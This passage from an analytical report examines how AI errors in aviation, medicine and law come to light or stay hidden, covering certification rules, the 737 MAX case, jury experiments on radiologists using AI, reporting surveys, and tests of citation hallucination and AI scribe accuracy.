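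A network with fixed weights can behave consistently, but it is hard to show that it will behave acceptably on untested inputs. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each. The FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance, and a company can't record a hazard that its engineers haven't thought of.

### Where the rules stand

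The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are both trying to replace the missing evidence. The FAA is learning from individual projects and plans to write general guidance afterwards. A company proposes a low-risk use, then works with the FAA to record in an *issue paper* what the company has to prove. The FAA is concentrating on *learned* systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, rather than *learning* systems, which keep changing. Each new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance again.

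In its roadmap, the FAA promised two draft policy documents by the end of 2024 and papers on specific uses in early 2026, but gave no date for full advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, though the agency could have finished some or circulated them by other means. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

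EASA has started with general rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to align aviation with the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also published a draft of its next guidance paper, and it took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and of AI that can act with little or no human involvement.

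A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019. Its standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would play a role similar to that of DO-178C for ordinary software. According to the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. A company can't use it for functions above level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December.

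The FAA's deeper objection is that the draft focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, report that the agency wants requirements for qualities such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For example, a company might have to show that its model's estimates of stopping distance are within 30 metres of the true figure in 99.9% of landings.

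A numerical limit of this kind would help errors surface once the system is in use, because an airline could check it against real landings. It could also let a maker excuse a missed warning as one of the 0.1% it had allowed for, much as a medical device maker can say that a missed bleed was within the tool's stated accuracy. EASA's approach helps more with finding the cause of an error, since the agency asks for records linking each version of a model to its data and training.

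### What regulators have approved

The clearest example of an approved neural network is a runway warning system from Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker. It alerts pilots when they may be unable to stop in time but doesn't operate the controls. Its neural networks are frozen, so they don't learn in flight. In December 2025 Brazil's regulator, ANAC, announced the system's approval and a special condition for AI in aircraft. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported that European approval followed in July.

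In the United States, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The agreement does not itself put the product in service. Cofer, who wrote the account of the agreement with two co-authors, works for Collins.

The FAA also counts ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, as developed through machine learning, though that label is debatable. Engineers modeled how aircraft move and assigned a penalty to each outcome, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation. The result is closer to a very large table of answers than to a neural network.

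Collins used its network in place of a slower algorithm, and Embraer chose its networks because they calculate quickly with little memory. Engineers can compare a network like Collins's with the slower algorithm at millions of points, but a camera system that looks for other aircraft has no equivalent formula. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes early work on two camera systems, for landing guidance and traffic detection. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway warnings to win approval first, followed by traffic detection. A cockpit chatbot would be harder still to certify because it can receive almost any question.

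### Failures that stay in the file

Suppose engineers find that a runway warning network reacts too late on short, wet runways. They log the problem, add more examples, retrain the network and test it again. The regulator may see the log, but another company making the same mistake probably won't.

Some faults remain after approval. According to the SAE and EUROCAE presentation, a deployed model can qualify "with or without Open Problem Reports", which are records of known faults that the company hasn't fixed. The same is true of ordinary aircraft software. The company explains why the remaining faults are acceptable, and the regulator decides whether it agrees. This is reasonable for a misspelled label on a display, but the public can't easily check the judgment in more serious cases.

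Issue papers normally stay confidential too, partly because they describe companies' designs. The FAA does publish special conditions, which are extra rules for unusual features. These list what the next company must prove but usually not what went wrong in the last company's tests. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and creating more stable policy. That would make the requirements more visible, but test failures would remain hard to see.

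### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a hazard that certification missed. The software involved, called MCAS, used rules written by engineers, not machine learning. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high during manual flight, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

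Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would counter it within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that Boeing concealed this from the FAA. Certification rules don't allow any single failure to have a catastrophic effect, so classifying the failure as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

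The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. Earlier that year, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said they didn't.

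Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the system. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

The problem could also have been caught the day before the Lion Air crash, when another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and recovered by switching off the motor that moves the tail surface. Their written report mentioned faulty instrument readings, but not the motor or the stall warning that had shaken the control column for most of the flight. The crew couldn't have named MCAS, because nobody had told them it existed. The mechanics worked on the symptoms in the report, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

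Flight recorders and wreckage exposed the hazard. Boeing described MCAS to airlines about two weeks after the first crash. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Congress made that estimate public a year later. The lawsuits revealed less about fault than they might have, because in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash and the families gave up punitive damages, so trials would deal only with how much compensation to pay.

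In theory, certification should move the discovery of faults to before release and out of public view. Both happened with MCAS, but the fault still reached passengers. Better traceability wouldn't have been enough, because engineers could already read every line of the code. They misjudged how pilots would react, and people who knew more didn't share what they knew.

That matters for the first approved AI systems, which are low-risk partly because a pilot can ignore their advice. But pilots may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If they come to rely on a runway warning, they could continue a landing they would otherwise have abandoned because no warning sounded. The hazard class would then be too low, and the required testing would be inadequate.

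Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA has also become slower to approve Boeing's designs. *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*, a German news report, says the agency was holding back the 737 MAX 10 over a software problem while the transport secretary called for faster certification. The public at least learns from such a delay that a problem exists.

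### The shortage of public reports about AI

Few public aviation reports clearly involve AI. No well-known accident report or *airworthiness directive* (a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance) attributes a failure to a trained model. Few neural networks have been approved, and most of those are new, so this absence is little evidence of how safe they are. Airworthiness directives also couldn't address a faulty writing assistant used in the hangar.

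Voluntary reports could cover both kinds of software, but only if the reporter knows that AI was involved and mentions it. A pilot who receives a wrong fuel figure from an AI planning tool may report it as a dispatcher's mistake, and a search of NASA's reports for "ChatGPT" would then miss the case. Similarly, pilots couldn't report MCAS by name before the first crash because they didn't know about it. After the crash, one captain wrote in a report to NASA that the MAX manual was "almost criminally insufficient".

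The best-known public failure of an airline's AI happened in customer service. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow that, so it refused him the discount, and it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Moffatt had a screenshot, a clear financial loss, a low-cost place to complain and a published decision, none of which is available to a mechanic whose AI assistant records the wrong valve.

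Unapproved AI can also affect approved products. According to Ryan, one finalist in EASA's 2026 competition for AI projects helps engineers with certification requirements, and another analyses safety reports. If the certification tool invents a test result and nobody notices, the error may end up in the approval file. The FAA holds companies responsible for such documents however they produce them. EASA suggests that an approved organisation's tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output, but should be qualified if people rely on unchecked output for safety-related work. Under that rule, the maintenance assistant would need either independent verification of all its output or qualification.

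### Legal protection for people who investigate and report

American law lets the public read accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) but bars anyone from using them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board distinguishes these reports, which contain its conclusions about the cause, from investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the recorded altitude and speed but needs other experts to argue that the software caused the crash.

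This protects learning better than the privilege for hospitals' safety analyses does, because other manufacturers can read what the NTSB found. It also makes cooperation easier for the company. Manufacturers often supply experts to an investigation, while victims' lawyers can't take part. The experts give investigators technical help they may badly need, but they also involve a company with a great deal to lose closely in the inquiry. Victims have to pay to establish a cause that the government may already have found.

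The EU's reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, protects reports about much smaller events. Staff have 72 hours to report a listed occurrence, and their organisation then has 72 hours to tell the authority. Employers may not punish people over what they report, and authorities generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they know about only because of the report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can still apply.

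A 2015 EU list of reportable occurrences includes misleading maintenance data that could lead to significant errors. That could cover an AI-written repair instruction, although an informal chatbot summary may not count as maintenance data. Staff can still report a misleading summary voluntarily, with protection similar to that for mandatory reports. Authorities across the EU share reports through a central database, without the names of the people involved. Regulators in other EU countries could therefore find out which tool wrote the instruction, but only if the original report named it. The public mostly sees summaries of the reports, so an outsider is unlikely to find out.

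## Experiments and surveys on how liability changes professional behaviour

The EU's reporting law protects aviation staff who admit a mistake. Most professionals who use AI have no such protection and have to think about how a court would interpret their records. Researchers can't tell from court files and device reports how much this worry changes behaviour, because the tools, the work and the law vary from case to case. In an experiment, they can change one fact, such as whether an AI flagged a scan, and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

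### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer and was facing a lawsuit, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. There were five versions of each story, assigned at random. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

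| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI warning clearly hurt the radiologist in the brain bleed case. It is unclear whether an AI that made the same mistake helped, because with about 130 people per version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

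Participants were more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rate. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false alarms better than the 1% figure, since an error rate that low makes the AI look very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such an accurate system missed it. Researchers could test this by giving the AI a higher miss rate, which should make jurors more lenient if Bernstein is right, or harsher if the bleed's apparent difficulty matters more. In the cancer case, the error rates changed the results by only six or seven points, which could be chance.

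These results give a radiologist's lawyer a reason to tell the court how often the AI is wrong. A lawsuit against a doctor could therefore make an AI's error rate public even if nobody sues its maker. The figure would probably come from the maker's own tests, though, and the AI may do worse at the hospital where the patient was treated.

### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up by the same team, published in Nature Health in March 2026, presents two versions of a case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleed, so the patient gets a drug against clots and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then again with it.

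*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the images once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read them twice. In both versions, the radiologist overruled a correct AI warning and the patient suffered the same injury. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the 53% figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI.

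Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, while these participants judged a short written case alone. Deliberation could widen the gap between the two groups. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from each group, a majority would initially side with the patient about 94% of the time after one reading and 47% after two. Good expert testimony could narrow the gap. Few malpractice claims reach a verdict, so any effect would come mainly through settlements, as lawyers and insurers guess what a jury would do.

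### Which errors leave evidence

Radiologists have long had trouble defending missed findings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the doctor who missed it. The defence can argue hindsight bias, because the patient's expert knew there was something to find. That argument is much weaker if an AI flagged the abnormality before anyone knew the patient's outcome. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer may be able to get them.

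If the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees that the scan is normal, the file shows no disagreement between them. The patient can still sue, but nothing in the record indicates that the AI influenced the radiologist. A false alarm that the radiologist accepts is even less likely to surface, because the follow-up scan is clear and the patient usually has no injury worth suing over. Logged AI results therefore make doctors' errors easier to prove than the AI's errors.

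In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says the risk of liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then face the expense and anxiety of unnecessary follow-up.

Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result could make the AI's errors easier to trace, provided the hospital saves the first reading. If a radiologist wrote "bleed", saw that the AI disagreed and changed the report to "no bleed", the saved reading would be good evidence that the AI caused the mistake. But the second reading takes time, and the follow-up didn't test whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

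*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses how developers can design both the medical advice an AI gives and the record that later liability depends on. For example, a developer could set its system to flag every borderline scan. The record would then rarely show that the AI had missed anything, and radiologists would have many more warnings to overrule at their own risk.

### Rejecting advice about treatment

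*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on treatment advice with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats it with new American participants and adds German adults and German physicians. It includes physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

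Participants read a story in which an AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
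|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Give the unusual dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Give it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whether or not the dose was standard, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. All three groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who went against both the AI and standard care.

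Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. It may still discourage them from correcting the AI when it recommends standard treatment for a patient who needs something else, because a doctor who objects then takes the greatest legal risk. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable, so a doctor could safely do either. All the participants judged a single cancer case, and most real decisions don't end in harm, so the ratings can't show how large the risk of objecting is overall.

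Using AI can also help or hurt auditors when jurors judge them. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI, rather than staff, chose which suspicious items to follow up. But in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, using AI reduced the harm to an audit firm that seemed too close to its client, perhaps because jurors don't expect software to favour the client. An audit firm's reasons to reveal or hide its use of AI may therefore depend on what jurors suspect its staff of doing.

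### Do professionals defer to AI to avoid blame?

Jurors' opinions affect which AI errors surface only if professionals anticipate those opinions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists follow an AI more closely when its results will stay on file. They analysed the decisions of five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with AI results the researchers had made up. Twelve of these results were deliberately wrong. In two of the sessions with AI results, the radiologists believed the results would be kept in the patient's file, but not in the third.

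| | No AI | AI result to be deleted | AI result to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up on 8 healthy X-rays that the AI flagged | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancers on 4 X-rays that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

In the third session with AI, the results would also be kept, but the AI drew a box around anything suspicious. The radiologists then missed an average of 20.7% of the four cancers.

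Wrong advice had a large effect, and keeping that advice on file had a small additional effect. Five radiologists judging eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two decisions. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. The radiologists knew that no patient could sue them, so a real record might have a larger effect. The result is suggestive, but I wouldn't base a policy on such a small difference.

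Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested blame more directly with 96 Chinese physicians in a 2026 study. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change the diagnosis. The groups differed in what they read about who was responsible:

- Physicians who read nothing about responsibility got 59.2% of the cases right.
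- Those who read that they alone were responsible got 59.6% right.
- Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, though that drop could be chance. Their confidence was also a much poorer guide to whether they were right.
- Those who got a reminder of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right.

In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians with sole responsibility agreed with the AI less than those who shared responsibility, contrary to what we would expect if fear of blame made doctors defer to it. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents wanted to share legal responsibility with the manufacturer. Liu and Wu's results suggest that such an arrangement could make doctors less careful, so that they notice fewer of the AI's errors. But the experiment assigned responsibility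 only through a sentence on a screen, which is a weak substitute for legal liability, and each group had only 24 physicians.

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Economic theory predicts the same deliberate ignorance from companies that fear lawsuits, although these participants were motivated by a bonus.

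Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The experiment didn't vary who would take the blame for a bad loan.

Employees who can't overrule an AI may hide its role. From 2019 to 2025, researchers followed a large German bank where an AI system made loan decisions that loan officers couldn't change. Recruiting News Network's *When employees are held accountable for AI generated decisions* reports that employees who have to explain such decisions sometimes reinterpret or conceal them to protect their credibility. A customer who hears a loan officer's own explanation for a refusal has no reason to suspect the software. The lawyers in *Fletcher* and *LNU* similarly played down their use of AI.

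### What health staff say about AI and blame

Doctors worry about being blamed both for following AI and for ignoring it. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried that relying on AI without thinking could count as negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted its advice. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 British clinicians feared the consequences of not following AI, while two thought the AI's records could help them justify a decision. A doctor quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, imagined a patient suing over "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

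It is less clear that these fears change how doctors practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes as plausible but untested the idea that AI will lead doctors to order defensive tests. Sánchez supports having clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. These records would make disagreements easier to study, but the physician in the 2025 interviews was worried about records of this kind.

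In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer commissioned a survey of 256 American health care providers and 262 administrators. Of these, 40% had come across an AI tool at work that their employer hadn't authorised, and nearly 20% had used one (Paone, 2026). Among the more experienced users, 42% cited speed, the most common reason for using one (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software, so it benefits from concern about unapproved alternatives.

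Unauthorised use makes errors harder to report. A nurse who reports a mistake in an unauthorised tool's output also has to admit to breaking a workplace rule. In the economists' decision rule, that is a further reason not to report. The hospital also can't count how often staff use a tool it doesn't know about. Many staff may not know what their employer allows. In a March 2026 poll described in TechTarget's *Survey*, 48% of clinicians used generative AI daily, but only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it.

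### Who would report an AI error?

*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 109 people who worked in or around health care in Romania, including managers, lawyers and IT staff. The 43 who had witnessed an AI error or near miss felt more confident about disclosing an error than the others did (3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), but they were also more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally (3.6 against 3.2).

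Across the sample, more defensive people tended to be less confident about disclosure, although the correlation was weak (−0.27). Nurses had the lowest average readiness to report, 2.6, and legal and compliance staff had the highest, 3.6. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the staff most prepared to report AI errors rarely work at the bedside, where they could see them happen. The sample included only 27 nurses and 11 legal and compliance staff, all from one network of institutions.

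People also express confidence and readiness more easily than they act on them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals about medical devices in general. About 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different studies, whose results varied widely. If they are comparable, fewer than four in ten of those who encountered an event had ever reported one. The share of events reported could be lower still, because someone who reported one event out of ten would count as having reported.

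People who don't file a report may still tell someone. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey about electronic medical records, found that Swiss physicians preferred telling colleagues and supervisors to using formal channels. A warning passed on this way can protect the next patient on the ward, but it won't reach other hospitals or the software's maker. The paper suggests letting physicians report a problem from inside the record software and attach a screenshot. For an AI error, that would make reporting quicker and preserve the output, which the physician might otherwise have to describe from memory.

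## Error rates found by deliberate testing

Surveys, court orders and device reports depend on someone noticing an AI error and choosing to report it. A tester instead gives the AI a task, checks the output against a known answer and counts the mistakes. Testers also know how many times they ran the system, so they can calculate an error rate. They can find errors that have no victim or opponent to expose them, which are the errors most likely to be missing from incident records.

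### Invented citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often chatbots invent cases, which court decisions can't show. They collected filings that contained invented cases and inferred 92 prompts that might have produced those filings. One prompt gives a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation to deny her a fee waiver. They ran the prompts through eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, and looked up the roughly 8,000 citations in the responses.

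About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models matched no real case or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. For a brief with ten citations, each equally likely to be wrong, the chance of at least one such error is about 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so checking takes longer.

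These rates probably overstate the risk for an average user, because the prompts came from filings that already contained errors. They also don't count real cases that the model misdescribed. Charlotin attributes this year's fall in court cases involving fake citations to better models. The rise to 6.57% is consistent with his explanation, since GPT-5.1 came out before the fall began. Running the same prompts through today's default model would be an easy way to test it.

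### Catching bad citations by computer

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find bad citations. They took excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by older models. The AI checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

| Error | Example | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
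|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A citation to a made-up series of law reports | 100% | 100% |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | "Boone v. Vinson" with the citation for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 100% |
| The page is wrong | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| The quotation is altered | "Exclusions" in place of "carve-outs" | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| The case doesn't support the point | A real case cited for something the court didn't decide | 83.2% | 60.3% |

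A database lookup is enough to catch the errors in the top two rows. Catching the others requires reading the opinion, and free copies often lack the official page numbers.

The checkers also raised many false alarms. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test set were bad. The share should be much lower in ordinary briefs, so an even larger proportion of flags would be false.

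Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts could screen filings on arrival, which would expose errors even when the opponent doesn't look for them. But a court would have to check the flagged citations, because the models also flag genuine ones. Of 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% and Gemini 66%. People without access to commercial databases would find it hardest to answer a false accusation.

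The checkers also found more than ten slips that lawyers had made without AI, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. A wrong citation therefore does not prove that someone used AI.

### Real cases that don't support the point

Legal research tools that retrieve real cases can still misstate them. Demir cites an older test in which commercial tools, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations, gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The products have since changed, so those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem still reaches courts. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted copying statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

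Demir's own test, from the same month, covers newer models but not those commercial tools. Each question uses a passage from a court opinion that cites a case and summarises its *holding*, the legal point the case decided. The test removes the summary and asks the model to choose from five possible holdings and "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

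On those 1,670 questions, the six chatbot-style models still chose a holding between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. GPT-4o-mini is by far the oldest of the six, but the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 also chose one 81% of the time. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a correct option.

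Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this weakness. A decision model from Perplexity scored 88.1% on the original questions, about the same as Gemini, but chose a holding on 56.5% of the questions where none was correct. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's model agreed, wrong holdings fell from 184 to 94 per 1,000 questions. But a person would then have to review 127 questions per 1,000 that did have a correct answer, up from 30.

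The test probably makes the models look worse than they would in careful legal research. Most were cheap, Demir ran the chatbots with little or no reasoning, and none of the models could look up the cited case. But lawyers do sometimes search for a precedent that doesn't exist, and a model that always offers the nearest match will then produce a misrepresentation.

### Audits of AI-written visit notes

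Several health systems and research groups have checked the notes that AI scribes draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in summer 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They scored each type of error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

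| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrongly included or misattributed remark from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but fabrications were about twice as likely to be serious. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had a serious error. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had a serious error. Physicians presumably corrected many of these before signing, and the corrections would rarely appear in incident records.

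The people using the scribe rated its notes themselves, which probably lowered the count. They had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. They also relied on memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so a physician who had forgotten a symptom would not have marked it as missing. Their standards seem to have varied too. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet in the 21 notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34% of the words. Some of those edits may have been stylistic.

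Clinicians in Hawaii were similarly positive. They gave 87% of 494 notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy and 83% for thoroughness (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). These are satisfaction scores, so they can't be converted into error rates.

Reviewers find many more errors when they know what a note should contain. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five scribes on recordings of 14 simulated visits and graded the notes against checklists. On average, 26% of the key details were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76% of the errors. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The worst error came from a free tool. The doctor in the recording had ordered immediate hospital admission and antibiotics for a patient with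 sepsis, but the note made both conditional.

A scripted visit can also expose errors that the doctor can't notice. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. Of these, 11 ended up in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. In one visit, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about poor hearing. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have no reason to question a note that left it out.

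### Ontario's procurement test

The government of Ontario, Canada, tested AI scribes before adding them to a list of approved products. Each vendor received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved scribes made errors. Nine invented information, such as "no masses found", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

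Seventeen of the 20 scribes missed important details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six did so in both. The auditor's summary chart counts only those six, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) repeated that figure as 30%. Omissions look like the least common problem by that count, but they are the most common when scribes that failed on either recording are included.

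The test had little effect on which products Ontario approved. Accuracy accounted for 4% of the maximum score, and a vendor could get zero for it and still pass. Vendors generated the notes themselves and only had to promise that they hadn't edited them. They could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result, so the scribes may be less accurate in ordinary use. The test revealed the errors before approval, but the public learned about them only through an audit.

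### Why the audits disagree

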